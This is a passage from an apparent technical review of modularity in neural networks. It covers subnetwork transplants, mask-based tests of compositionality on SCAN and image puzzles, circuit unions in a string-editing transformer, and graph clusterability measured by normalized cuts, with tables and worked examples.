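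A random selection of the original weights, matched for size in each layer, also helped, but the network needed about six times as much data to perform perfectly. Letting the transplanted weights change during training made little difference for the trained subnetwork but a large difference for the random selection. This suggests that the trained subnetwork was usable without changes, whereas the random selection mainly provided a better starting point for training.

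Transplanting a subnetwork that computes a² gave smaller and less consistent benefits, and the networks that received it did not reach perfect accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this subnetwork may contain less useful structure because it depends on only one of the two inputs.

They also tried the method on image classifiers, which tend to rely on texture more than people do. To remove texture, they divided each photograph into segments and filled each segment with its average colour. They trained a mask on these flattened images, transplanted the resulting subnetwork into a new network, and trained the rest of that network only on ordinary photographs. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer.

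| Network | Ordinary images | Flattened images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, from scratch | 68.9 | 24.7 |
| ResNet-18, with transplant | 80.7 | 55.6 |
| ResNet-18, pre-trained | 95.4 | 36.8 |
| Vision transformer, from scratch | 58.4 | 23.4 |
| Vision transformer, with transplant | 83.4 | 66.0 |
| Vision transformer, pre-trained | 97.1 | 57.3 |

The pre-trained networks had been trained on far more photographs, which helps explain their lead on ordinary images. On flattened images, the networks with a transplant did better than both alternatives. The transplant was less useful on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. ResNet-18 with a transplant classified 27.1 per cent of these by shape, compared with 18.9 per cent for the pre-trained network, but the vision transformer with a transplant classified only 20.0 per cent by shape, compared with 28.5 per cent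 for its pre-trained version.

A successful transplant does not show that the original network used the subnetwork as a unit, because a subnetwork assembled by the mask search would transplant just as well. Within the pre-trained ResNet-18, the subnetwork scored 73.8 per cent on flattened images, twice the full network's score, so the mask had brought out an ability that the full network did not show. Masks on randomly initialized networks reached only about 35 per cent, so most of the ability depended on the trained weights.

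### Why weights and components give different answers

The low reuse in the small networks and the high reuse in GPT-2 Medium are compatible, partly because a head is a much larger unit than a weight. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, each with about 260,000 weights. Two tasks can depend on the same head and still use different weights inside it. For example, a mover head could copy names mainly through some of its weights and colours mainly through others. Reuse would then be complete when measured by heads, although the weight masks might barely overlap.

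The architectures also differ in how much routing the network must learn. All the heads in a transformer read from and write to a common set of values at each word, called the residual stream, and each head applies the same weights at every position in the text. A mover head can therefore copy the second word or the tenth without learning to copy twice. The double-addition network lacks this arrangement, so it must learn to bring its two pairs into a common form. If the routing explanation is right, a transformer should reuse weights within a layer more than the double-addition network does, and should duplicate them more when it needs the same function in two different layers.

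Spare capacity may also affect whether tasks share weights. The small networks had far more weights than their tasks required, and the scrambled-digit tasks shared weights only when capacity ran out. A language model has to fit many tasks into its weights, which may favour general-purpose heads. The lower overlap in GPT-2 XL fits this explanation, but the evidence is weak because Merullo and colleagues examined only two tasks in that model, and only the heads that act directly on the answer.

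The difference in unit size would be the easiest of these explanations to check. Researchers could train one weight mask for names and another for colours in GPT-2 Medium, then measure how much the masks overlap inside the 25 shared heads. They would also need to delete each mask's weights and test the model on the other task, since two masks can differ only because the search picked different weights from a redundant set.

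## Whether subtasks are solved by separable parts

A network has structural compositionality if it solves a compound task through separable subnetworks, one for each subtask. For example, suppose a network is used to classify whether one shape is both inside another and touching it. It could detect "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results, or it could store a template of shapes that meet both conditions, without computing either condition alone.

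Lepori and colleagues, who introduced the term, set two conditions. Each subtask must have a subnetwork that performs it but not the other, and removing this subnetwork from the full network must harm that subtask while leaving the other largely intact.

Most earlier research instead tested compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar elements correctly. Neural networks often fail such tests, but Lepori and colleagues argue that failure is weak evidence about a network's structure. For example, a system with separate detectors for shape and colour might still label a blue circle red if it assigns blue a very low prior probability. Success is also ambiguous, because a new combination may resemble a stored template.

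### Masks trained on part of the data

Csordás and colleagues used masks to investigate why networks generalize poorly on SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into moves. In one version of SCAN, the training examples include "jump" only on its own, along with many combinations of other commands. The test examples combine "jump" with words such as "twice", and networks trained this way do badly on them. A network may have learned a general rule for "twice" but represent "jump" in a form that the rule cannot use, or it may have learned no general rule, only patterns that indicate when each move should appear.

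To find out, Csordás and colleagues first trained a network on commands of every kind, including combinations with "jump". They then froze it, trained a mask on the restricted training examples, and tested the masked network on the combinations missing from those examples. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The full network can carry out all the commands, so it has had enough evidence to represent "jump" properly.
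2. The mask removes the weights that the restricted examples do not need.
3. The restricted examples still illustrate every rule that the test commands require.
4. If the network applied general rules, the same weights would serve both sets of commands, and the masked network would pass the test.
5. The masked network does much worse on the test commands.
6. The full network therefore relies on weights specific to certain combinations, and its solution is not compositional.

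The result held for an LSTM and a transformer, and for a version of SCAN in which the test commands are longer than the training commands. The masked networks did somewhat better than networks trained only on the restricted examples, so the remaining weights kept some benefit from the full training.

In the LSTM, the mask for the restricted "jump" examples removed almost half of the weights leading to the "jump" move in the output layer. Csordás and colleagues think this suggests that the network detects patterns that call for a jump and combines them in the output layer. They expect a general solution to manipulate variables instead, so that "twice" would repeat whatever action it received.

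They found the same problem on the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school-level questions written as text. The five tasks were adding or subtracting, solving linear equations, differentiating, sorting, and collecting the terms of a polynomial. For each task, they trained a transformer on easy, medium and hard questions, then trained a mask on only the easy ones. Accuracy on the hard questions fell in all five tasks. The size of the fall is difficult to interpret because the hard sets may contain some easy questions, which the masked network can still answer.

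Step 4 is the weak point, because examples can illustrate a rule without using all the weights that implement it. Suppose a network has a single general adder, with some weights that handle carrying, and none of the easy sums requires a carry. The mask will delete the carrying weights and the network will fail on harder sums, even though it used the same adder for all sums.

The "jump" experiment has a similar problem. In the restricted examples, a jump is always the whole answer, so the mask only has to keep enough weights to produce it in that case. If several weights normally carry the signal together, the sparsity penalty will remove any that aren't needed there. The remaining weights may be too few to produce a jump in the middle of a longer sequence.

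If the network had passed, that would therefore have been strong evidence that it applies general rules, but it could have failed for several reasons. A useful control would be to run the same procedure on a network known to apply general rules. If that network's accuracy also fell, the drop on SCAN would be much weaker evidence that the solution is made of patterns.

### Looking for a named subtask

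Lepori and colleagues started from the subtasks instead. Their networks solve odd-one-out puzzles with four images. In three of the images, one shape lies inside another and touches it, and in the fourth at least one of these conditions fails. Each network converts each image into a list of numbers, compares the lists in pairs and picks the image least similar to the others. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

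After training a network on these puzzles, they froze its weights and used continuous sparsification to train a mask for each subtask. In the puzzles used to train the "inside" mask, the three matching images each have one shape inside the other, whether or not the shapes touch. The odd image has no shape inside another.

They then tested each mask on two kinds of puzzle. In both kinds, the three matching images meet both conditions, as in the original training. The odd image fails only the "inside" condition in one kind and only the "contact" condition in the other. If the network is structurally compositional, two predictions follow:

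- The "inside" subnetwork should do better on the inside puzzles than on the contact puzzles.
- The full network with that subnetwork removed should do better on the contact puzzles than on the inside puzzles.

If the network has learned only the combination, neither version should favour one kind of puzzle.

A third subtask, "number", requires the matching images to contain the same number of shapes. Lepori and colleagues trained networks on each of the three possible pairs of subtasks. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and the larger Wide ResNet50, and left out a vision transformer because it never exceeded 90 per cent accuracy. They trained three copies of each network from different random starting points.

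They also trained BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, on puzzles made of sentences. In one puzzle, the matching sentences have a singular subject and a singular verb, as in "the farmer near the parents is old". The odd sentence has either a plural subject or a plural verb. Another puzzle uses pronouns such as "herself" and "themselves", which must agree with an earlier noun, the antecedent. Both puzzles also come in a plural version.

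As predicted, every type of subnetwork did better on its own subtask than on the other, but the ablations gave mixed results. The table shows where removing a subnetwork produced a statistically significant difference between the two kinds of puzzle, and where that difference was distinguishable from the result in a network with random weights.

| Network and compound task | Subnetwork removed | Significant difference | Distinguishable from random |
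|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, inside and contact | Inside | No | No |
| ResNet50, inside and contact | Contact | No | No |
| ResNet50, inside and number | Inside | Yes | Yes |
| ResNet50, inside and number | Number | Yes | Yes |
| ResNet50, number and contact | Number | No | No |
| ResNet50, number and contact | Contact | Yes | Yes |
| BERT-Small, subject and verb | Subject | Yes | Yes |
| BERT-Small, subject and verb | Verb | No | Yes |
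| BERT-Small, pronoun and antecedent | Pronoun | Yes | Yes |
| BERT-Small, pronoun and antecedent | Antecedent | Yes | Yes |

Only two of these five compound tasks gave a significant result for both subtasks. In Wide ResNet50, the difference was significant only for contact, in both of its compound tasks. Because the score is a difference between two accuracies, it can also be large when the ablation damages both subtasks, as long as it damages one more than the other.

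### The number and contact case

When ResNet50 learned number and contact together, removing the contact subnetwork had the predicted effect, but removing the number subnetwork did not. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the network detects contact with a small, modular subnetwork, while its processing of number is more spread out.

The sizes of their masks don't fit this description well. In two of the three networks, the contact masks kept between 31 and 42 per cent of the weights they covered, while the number masks kept between 0.8 and 2.5 per cent. Those number masks covered the whole network, whereas the contact masks covered only the last of its four stages. Both subtasks probably need the early stages to detect edges and outlines, so deleting a few weights there could harm both. The number subtask may therefore look diffuse because its mask covered the early stages.

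The same choice limits the positive results. In 16 of the 18 combinations of network and subtask for ResNet50, the best setting masked only the last one or two stages. The earlier stages stayed in place in both the subnetwork and the ablated network. These experiments can therefore show that the later layers treat the subtasks separately, but not that each subtask has its own path from the image to the answer. Most of the masks for BERT-Small covered the whole network, so this limit applies less to its results.

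### The random-model controls

Lepori and colleagues repeated the mask training on networks with random weights, since masks can create subnetworks in untrained networks. These subnetworks also did better on their own subtask than on the other. For ResNet50, the subnetworks' selectivity did not differ significantly between trained and random networks in any of the six conditions. This is unsurprising, because the "inside" mask is trained on puzzles that reward ignoring contact. The first prediction therefore provides little evidence about what ResNet50 had learned, and the case for structural compositionality depends on the ablations.

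Removing a subnetwork from a random, untrained ResNet50 left accuracy at chance on both kinds of puzzle. But that network presumably had little ability to begin with, so this control adds little to a test of whether the difference is zero. In the random BERT-Small, the ablated network often did better on the subtask whose subnetwork was missing, the opposite of the prediction. This explains the result for verbs in the table, where the trained network differed clearly from the random one although its own difference was not significant.

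The comparison also favours the trained networks because each of their masks used the best of 24 settings. The random networks reused those settings without a search of their own. The control therefore can't show how large a difference the same search could have found in a random network.

Another check weakly supports the claim that the subtasks have separate weights. In one ResNet50 trained on the inside and number subtasks, the weights kept for each had an IoU of 0.03 to 0.12 in the convolutional layers. Random masks of the same overall sizes would have an IoU of about 0.1, so the overlap is roughly what chance would produce. This shows that the subtasks do not rely heavily on the same weights, but not that training separated them.

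### Detectors or templates

A network could pass both ablation tests without having a general detector for "inside". It could instead store one template for images where the objects touch but neither is inside the other, and another for images where one object is inside the other but they don't touch. The "inside" mask would then keep the first template, and removing that template would harm only the inside puzzles.

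Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by training the "inside" mask only on shapes that touch, then testing it on shapes that don't. The mask should still work if it isolates a general detector, but not if it isolates a template for touching shapes. As with SCAN, a pass would be more informative than a failure, because the mask might delete parts of a general detector that touching shapes do not need.

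### The effect of pre-training

Lepori and colleagues also compared networks trained on the puzzles from scratch with pre-trained networks. For BERT-Small, pre-training on ordinary text made the ablation results more consistent with modular subnetworks and less variable between repeated searches. However, two of the three pre-trained models failed to learn the singular pronoun puzzle, reaching accuracies of about 65 per cent, so the pre-training evidence for that puzzle comes from a single model.

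The benefit of pretraining for language is plausible, because predicting ordinary sentences already requires a model to track whether nouns and verbs are singular or plural. The model can then use these separately developed abilities to solve the puzzles, whereas a model trained from scratch learns only from examples that combine the two subtasks.

Pre-training brought no clear benefit for ResNet50. This may not reflect a difference between images and language, because the two networks were pre-trained very differently. BERT-Small had learned from a large body of general text, while ResNet50 learned only from the puzzle images, using SimCLR, a method that trains a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image. Pre-training ResNet50 on a large collection of ordinary photographs would allow a closer comparison.

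### Why the two studies conflict less than they seem to

Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks do not learn compositional solutions, while Lepori and colleagues conclude that they often do. Neither group encouraged its networks to be modular. The two studies differ mainly in what they tested. Csordás and colleagues used a mask to find weights that solve a subset of the SCAN commands, then tested whether those weights were enough to solve the rest. Lepori and colleagues used a mask to find weights that perform one subtask of an image puzzle, then tested whether removing them made the network fail at that subtask but still perform the other.

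Lepori and colleagues point out that the SCAN experiment did not include a search for an operation such as "repeat", which would turn "jump twice" into two jumps. A network could have both a separable subnetwork for repeating and extra weights for particular combinations. Removing the extra weights would cause the failure seen on SCAN, but a search for "repeat" would still find its subnetwork.

A network can judge "inside" and "contact" in parallel from the same image and combine the results at the end, whereas "jump twice" requires one operation to act on the result of another. The image experiments therefore provide evidence that a network has separable parts, but not that it can pass the output of one part to another. They also don't test new combinations, and Lepori and colleagues leave open how structural compositionality relates to compositional generalization.

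Searching for named operations in SCAN would connect the two studies. Researchers could train a mask to find the weights used to repeat actions, remove those weights from the full network, and check whether "walk twice" and "jump twice" both fail while "walk left" still works. If only "walk twice" failed, the network would have learned repetition separately for each action.

### Combining circuits for string operations

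If a network has separable parts, it might be possible to combine them into something that neither part can do alone. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried this with a transformer of 58 million parameters that edits strings of symbols. It had learned ten operations and combinations of them. Given the string A B C, for example, four of the operations return:

- copy: A B C
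- echo: A B C C
- repeat: A B C A B C
- reverse: C B A

For each operation, Mondorf and colleagues trained a mask to reproduce the full model's output. The masks apply to neuron activations, not weights, and replace each removed activation with its average value for that operation. The resulting circuits kept from 13 per cent of the activations (for copy) to 39 per cent (for prepend, which swaps the order of two strings). They also tested the method on small transformers compiled from written programs, where the correct circuit is known, and it recovered every neuron in that circuit.

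Several circuits could also copy. The repeat circuit copied correctly 90 per cent of the time and the echo circuit 83 per cent, but the copy circuit could perform neither repeat nor echo. One would expect this if the larger operations include copying. Each of the other circuits contains only 42 to 57 per cent of the copy circuit's activations, so Mondorf and colleagues overstate the overlap when they describe the copy circuit as largely embedded in the others.

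Two circuits were combined by taking the union of their masks, which keeps every activation that either circuit keeps. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, for the union of the repeat and reverse circuits.

| Circuit | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 90 | 6 | 86 | 12 |
| Reverse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| Union of both | 80 | 78 | 69 | 10 |

The union gained the ability to do echo, which neither circuit could do well alone, but almost entirely lost the ability to do reverse. Other unions also gained some abilities and lost others. The circuit for swap, which exchanges the first and last symbols, scored 7 per cent on shift, which moves the first symbol to the end. The circuit for reverse scored 0 on shift. Their union reached 33 per cent on shift, but accuracy fell from 94 to 60 per cent on swap and from 96 to 45 per cent on reverse.

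Mondorf and colleagues see some degree of modularity in these results. They suggest that adding the second circuit moves the first circuit's activations towards a state the model can use for another task. But if the circuits were independent modules, their union should keep both original abilities. The new ability is also not a combination of the old ones, since neither repeating nor reversing a string produces an echo.

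A simpler explanation is that the union restores part of the full model, which already performs echo almost perfectly. The sizes and overlap of the two circuits imply that the union keeps about 28 per cent of all activations, nearly twice as many as the echo circuit, so it may contain enough of the echo circuit to perform the task. Adding the same number of randomly chosen activations to the repeat circuit would test this. If echo improved just as much, the gain would not be specific to reverse.

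These circuits come from an ordinarily trained network, and the researchers combined them without changing any weights, so the experiment tests what the network already contains. However, it is better evidence that the network's abilities overlap than that its parts compose. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) keeps the masks for addition, multiplication and squaring separate when it composes the subnetworks, but its network was trained with a penalty on large weights.

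### Subnetworks trained to be combined

Training networks to be recombined is a different test from searching an ordinary network for separable parts. In *Composable Sparse Subnetworks via Maximum-Entropy Principle*, Caso, Fonio and colleagues (2026) trained sparse networks that each recognize only some of the classes in a dataset. The loss rewards each network for classifying its own classes correctly and staying uncertain about everything else. Repeated pruning then removes the smallest weights.

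The uncertainty matters when the networks are combined. Suppose one network is trained to classify cats and dogs, another is trained to classify cars and trucks, and both are given an image of a truck. An ordinary classifier trained only on cats and dogs might give "dog" a high score. A network trained to be uncertain about such images gives all the classes similar scores, so "truck" still has the highest score when the two networks' scores are averaged.

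Caso and colleagues combined their networks either by averaging these scores or by adding their weights to make one network. They tested several architectures on image, text and tabular data, and report that the combination often matched a network trained on all the classes. Adding the weights is the more demanding test because networks that work well individually can interfere once their weights are added, whereas averaging scores keeps them separate until the final answer. For the simpler models and datasets, they found that the networks were mode-connected, meaning that a path through the space of possible weights joins them without a large rise in error. They use this to justify adding the weights.

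Here the training procedure builds in both the specialization and the ability to combine. The merged networks' success shows that such modules are possible, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces them. *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (2021) comes closer to testing this, because it uses weight masks to extract modules for groups of classes from a trained classifier and recombines them without retraining. It also favours masks that keep the same weights for different modules, which makes the recombined model smaller. Because the modules share weights, they are not separate in the sense that structural compositionality requires, even though they can be recombined.

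Both methods join classifiers side by side to cover more classes. Neither requires one module to use another's output, the way a multiplier must use an adder's output to compute (c + d)·e.

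## Dividing the weight graph into groups of neurons

A mask search starts from a task, so it can find only the modules that a researcher has thought to test for. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) starts from the weights instead. It treats a trained network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as links of different strengths, and measures how well the graph divides into groups, a property called clusterability. The calculation uses no images, activations or labels, so the groups it finds are structural modules.

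### Turning weights into a graph

In a fully connected network, each neuron is a node of the graph, including the input pixels and the output neurons. An edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. The edges have no direction, and the graph leaves out the biases.

In a convolutional network, each node is a channel, the output of one image filter. A filter has a small grid of weights, often three by three, for each input channel, and the edge strength is the sum of the absolute values in that grid. Filan and colleagues leave out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end of these networks.

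The graph discards some information that matters to the computation. If two strong paths carry the same signal to a neuron with opposite signs, the signals cancel, but the graph still shows two strong connections.

### The normalized cut

Let A_ij be the strength of the edge between neurons *i* and *j*, or zero if they have no edge. The degree of a neuron is the total strength of its edges, and the volume of a group X is the total degree of its neurons:

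d_i = Σ_j A_ij

vol(X) = Σ d_i, over all neurons *i* in X.

An edge inside the group counts twice towards the volume, once for each end, while an edge that leaves the group counts once. If W(X, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave X, the normalized cut of a division into *k* groups is

n-cut = W(X₁, rest) / vol(X₁) + … + W(X_k, rest) / vol(X_k).

For example, suppose neurons *a* and *b* in one layer connect to *c* and *d* in the next. The links *a–c* and *b–d* have strength 1, and the cross links *a–d* and *b–c* have strength 0.1. Every neuron then has a degree of 1.1, so the groups {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*} each have a volume of 2.2. The two cross links leave each group, with a total strength of 0.2, and the n-cut is

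0.2/2.2 + 0.2/2.2 = 0.18.

If all four links have strength 1, each group has a volume of 4 and two links cross between the groups, so the n-cut is 2/4 + 2/4 = 1. Grouping the neurons by layer would give 2, the highest possible value for two groups, because every link would then cross between them.

Dividing by the volume stops the search from splitting off tiny groups. *GANC* (2011) explains that minimizing only the total strength of the cut edges often produces many very small clusters. For example, the smallest cut might separate one neuron whose only edge has a strength of 0.01. In the n-cut, that neuron would contribute 0.01/0.01 = 1, the worst score a group can have.

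The n-cut divided by *k* is the average share of a group's volume that comes from edges leaving the group. This share is 9 per cent in the first example and 50 per cent with four equal links. Hod and colleagues include a factor of one half in their definition, so their n-cut for the same division is half as large.

### Spectral clustering

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently for every large graph. Filan and colleagues use normalized spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem:

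1. Put the edge strengths in a matrix A and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D.
2. Compute the normalized Laplacian, L = D⁻¹(D − A).
3. Find the *k* eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per neuron, that L simply multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue.
4. Give each neuron *k* coordinates, which are its entries in the *k* eigenvectors.
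5. Group the neurons by their coordinates using k-means. This algorithm assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.
6. Calculate the n-cut of the resulting groups.

Multiplying L by a list of numbers, one per neuron, gives the difference between each neuron's number and the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers. An eigenvector with a small eigenvalue therefore assigns similar numbers to strongly connected neurons, which makes it useful for grouping them.

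In the four-neuron example, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector gives every neuron the same number. The next eigenvector gives 1 to *a* and *c* and −1 to *b* and *d*. The values of *a*'s neighbours have a weighted average of (1 × 1 − 0.1 × 1)/1.1 = 0.82, so the eigenvalue is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. K-means then separates the neurons with positive values from those with negative values, which gives the two groups with the n-cut of 0.18.

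The method is approximate, so it may not return the best division. Filan and colleagues define a network's n-cut as the n-cut of the division the method returns, usually with 12 groups.

### Absolute and relative clusterability

A lower n-cut means higher absolute clusterability. In a graph without structure, an edge from one of 12 equal groups would end in the same group about one time in 12. Each group would therefore add 11/12 to the n-cut, for a total of 11. Randomly initialized networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons have n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. These are slightly below 11 partly because the algorithm searches for a division with a low n-cut, and some divisions have lower n-cuts than others even when the weights are random.

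Comparing trained networks with initialized ones rules out layer sizes and random starting weights alone as the explanation for a low n-cut, but the sizes of the trained weights could still contribute. Training may leave a few large weights and many near zero, and such unevenness makes a graph easier to divide, even if the large weights are in random places.

Relative clusterability addresses this problem by comparing the trained network with shuffled copies of itself. Filan and colleagues make 50 copies, randomly shuffling the weights within each layer, and cluster each one. The copies have the same number of zeros and the same weight sizes in each layer as the trained network, so a lower n-cut in the trained network must come from how its weights are arranged. If the arrangement made no difference, a network would have a lower n-cut than all 50 of its copies about once in 51 attempts.

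Shuffling also changes each neuron's total weight. In MNIST, the pixels near the border are almost always black, so their weights get almost no gradient from the task, while weights from the central pixels grow. Shuffling removes this difference along with any groups. A trained network could therefore differ from its shuffles partly because some of its neurons have much more total weight than others.

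A stricter control shuffles only the nonzero weights, so the same pairs of neurons stay connected. This tests whether the sizes of those weights matter, or only which connections remain after pruning.

### Results for fully connected networks

Filan and colleagues trained five networks in each condition, measured them, then pruned away 90 per cent of the weights during further training and measured them again. Some networks used dropout, and others used an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss, or an L2 penalty, which adds their squares. The table gives the average n-cuts for MNIST, on which all the networks reached about 98 per cent accuracy.

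| Training | Trained | Shuffled | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| Plain, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2, pruned | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

Pruning lowered the n-cut of the plain networks by 1.14 and that of their shuffles by 0.98, so most of the gain in absolute clusterability comes from having fewer weights. The gap between the trained networks and their shuffles still widened from 0.14 to 0.30.

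Dropout had a larger effect on relative clusterability, with a gap of 0.90 after pruning. This is surprising because dropout discourages a neuron from relying on a few others, so one might expect it to spread the neuron's connections more widely. Results were similar on Fashion-MNIST, a comparable collection of clothing images.

The L1 networks show a weakness of the shuffled control. After pruning, their shuffles had an average n-cut of only 2.72, far below that of any trained network in the table. This is probably because the penalty leaves a few large weights among many tiny ones. Shuffling scatters the large weights, and each may then join two neurons that have only weak connections to anything else. Such pairs make excellent clusters but would be useless for recognizing digits, because a trained network needs its large weights to form continuous paths from the pixels to the output. A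 network can therefore have a higher n-cut than its shuffles because the shuffles contain isolated fragments.

Some L2 networks also had n-cuts near zero because small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero, arguing that the low values did not describe most of the network. Retraining is reasonable for measuring absolute clusterability, but it would bias the comparison against L2 networks if the shuffles were not treated the same way.

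### Dependence on the dataset and the number of groups

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, divided each network into four groups of neurons and compared its n-cut with those of 320 shuffles. Without dropout, all ten pruned networks trained on Fashion-MNIST had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles, as did seven of the ten trained on MNIST and one of the ten trained on CIFAR-10. Five of the CIFAR-10 networks had a higher n-cut than all their shuffles. With dropout, nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles.

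The CIFAR-10 networks received small greyscale versions of the photographs and reached only about 42 per cent accuracy with or without dropout. Poor accuracy alone therefore cannot explain why so few of the networks without dropout were clusterable.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes even the successful networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense", and the 12-group results support this. In the pruned dropout networks trained on MNIST, the groups were better separated than chance would predict, but edges leaving a group still made up 70 per cent of its volume on average, compared with 77 per cent in the shuffled networks and about 86 per cent at initialization.

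Some of the results are weaker when the networks are compared with the stricter shuffles, which keep the pattern of connections. None of the ten Fashion-MNIST networks trained without dropout had a lower n-cut than all 320 of these shuffles, although seven of the ten trained with dropout did. The dropout networks had an average n-cut of 1.73, compared with 1.79 for the stricter shuffles and 2.01 for the ordinary ones. About three quarters of the difference between the dropout networks and the ordinary shuffles thus came from which connections survived pruning, and the rest came from how the weights were arranged on those connections.

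Results with seven and ten groups resembled those with four, but with only two groups, no network trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled versions. This may be because two groups can separate the early layers from the late ones, a division that shuffling within layers preserves. A network with four hidden layers has five sets of weights. If each set has the same total strength, dividing the network at the middle set gives an n-cut of 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4. The observed values were about 0.3 for both trained and shuffled networks. With more groups, some clusters may still partly reflect the order of the layers, which is not what researchers usually mean by a module.

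### Learning, memorizing and parallel tasks

Gradient descent might produce clusters whatever the network learns. To test this, Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, which the networks could not learn. The n-cut stayed at about 10.3 before pruning. After pruning it fell to 9.34, but the shuffles had almost the same value, 9.33. Training for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 20 made no difference.

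They then reduced the dataset to 3,000 noise images, which networks without dropout could memorize. After pruning, all ten of these networks had lower n-cuts than every shuffle, averaging 8.75 against 9.15 for the shuffles. Clusterability therefore seems to accompany successful learning, not merely repeated weight updates. The result also shows that black border pixels cannot fully explain clusterability, because the pixels in noise images do not differ systematically from one another.

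But noise with random labels has no natural subtasks. If memorizing it produces as much relative clusterability as learning to recognize digits, a clusterable network has not necessarily divided its task into meaningful parts.

Filan and colleagues also designed tasks that should favour separate processing. In one, each image contains two digits side by side, and the network must add them and return the last digit of the sum. In the comparison task, both halves show the same digit and the network only has to name it. After pruning, the addition networks had an average n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffled versions, while the naming networks had 8.92, against 9.04. The larger gap for the addition networks fits the idea that they process the two halves separately, although we cannot confirm from the n-cut alone that any cluster handles one half.

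The clothing version gave weaker support. Networks that added the class numbers were only slightly more clusterable relative to their shuffles than networks that named a repeated item, and their absolute n-cut was higher. Another experiment mixed digits with images of vertical lines that the network had to count. If separate regions processed the two kinds of image, networks trained on the mixture should have had a lower n-cut than networks trained on either dataset alone. Their n-cuts instead fell between those for lines and digits.

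### Results for convolutional networks

The pattern was much weaker in small convolutional networks with three layers of 64 channels. Plain networks trained on MNIST had an average n-cut of 10.69 before pruning, almost identical to the 10.67 of their shuffled versions. Pruning lowered the average to 10.46, but it lowered that of the shuffled versions further, to 10.03, and none of the pruned networks was relatively clusterable. Dropout did not change this. An L2 penalty made the unpruned networks highly clusterable, with an n-cut of 8.05 compared with 10.25 for their shuffled versions, but this advantage disappeared after pruning.

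In VGG-16, a larger convolutional network, training on CIFAR-10 produced relative clusterability in most networks only when it combined dropout with pruning. All five networks trained this way had a lower n-cut than every shuffle, averaging 6.34 against 7.98 for the shuffles. Adding an L2 penalty gave a similar result in four of five networks.

Filan and colleagues also examined six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, comparing each with 100 shuffles.

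| Network | Trained | Shuffled | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 5.0% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1.4% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 1.1% |

Five of the networks had a lower n-cut than all 100 of their shuffles, and Inception-V3 had a lower n-cut than 99 of its shuffles. The differences are statistically reliable, but in the last three networks they are only around one per cent. Inception-V3 looks the most modular by absolute n-cut, but its shuffles score almost as low, so nearly all of that modularity comes from its architecture, in which layers split into parallel branches. The comparison includes only one trained copy of each network, so it does not measure how much the result varies between training runs.

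### Rescaling a neuron without changing the function

A more basic objection is that two networks can compute exactly the same function and have different graphs. Because a ReLU neuron sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive sums unchanged, multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels this change, so the network gives the same output for every input even though its edge strengths are different.

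Suppose the four-neuron network gains two output neurons, *e* and *f*. The links *c–e* and *d–f* have strength 1, and the cross links *c–f* and *d–e* have strength 0.1. The groups {*a*, *c*, *e*} and {*b*, *d*, *f*} again have an n-cut of 0.18. Now multiply the weights into *c* by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10:

| Edge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *a–c* | 1 | 10 |
| *b–c* | 0.1 | 1 |
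| *c–e* | 1 | 0.1 |
| *c–f* | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The edges between the two groups now have a total strength of 1.21, and the group volumes are 21.41 and 5.21. The n-cut of the same division rises to

1.21/21.41 + 1.21/5.21 = 0.29.

The best division also changes. Output *e* now has equally strong links to *c* and *d*, and moving it into the second group lowers the n-cut to 0.28. A clustering algorithm could therefore assign *e* to a different module even though the network still computes the same function.

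Normalization removes this ambiguity by fixing the scale of every hidden neuron. Filan and colleagues treat a neuron's incoming weights and bias as a list *v* with length

x = √(Σ v_j²).

The normalization goes through the layers in order, multiplying each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by √2/x, where x is the neuron's incoming length, and its outgoing weights by x/√2. Every hidden neuron then has an incoming length of √2, and the network still computes the same function. In the example, normalizing the original and rescaled networks produces the same graph, with an n-cut of 0.18.

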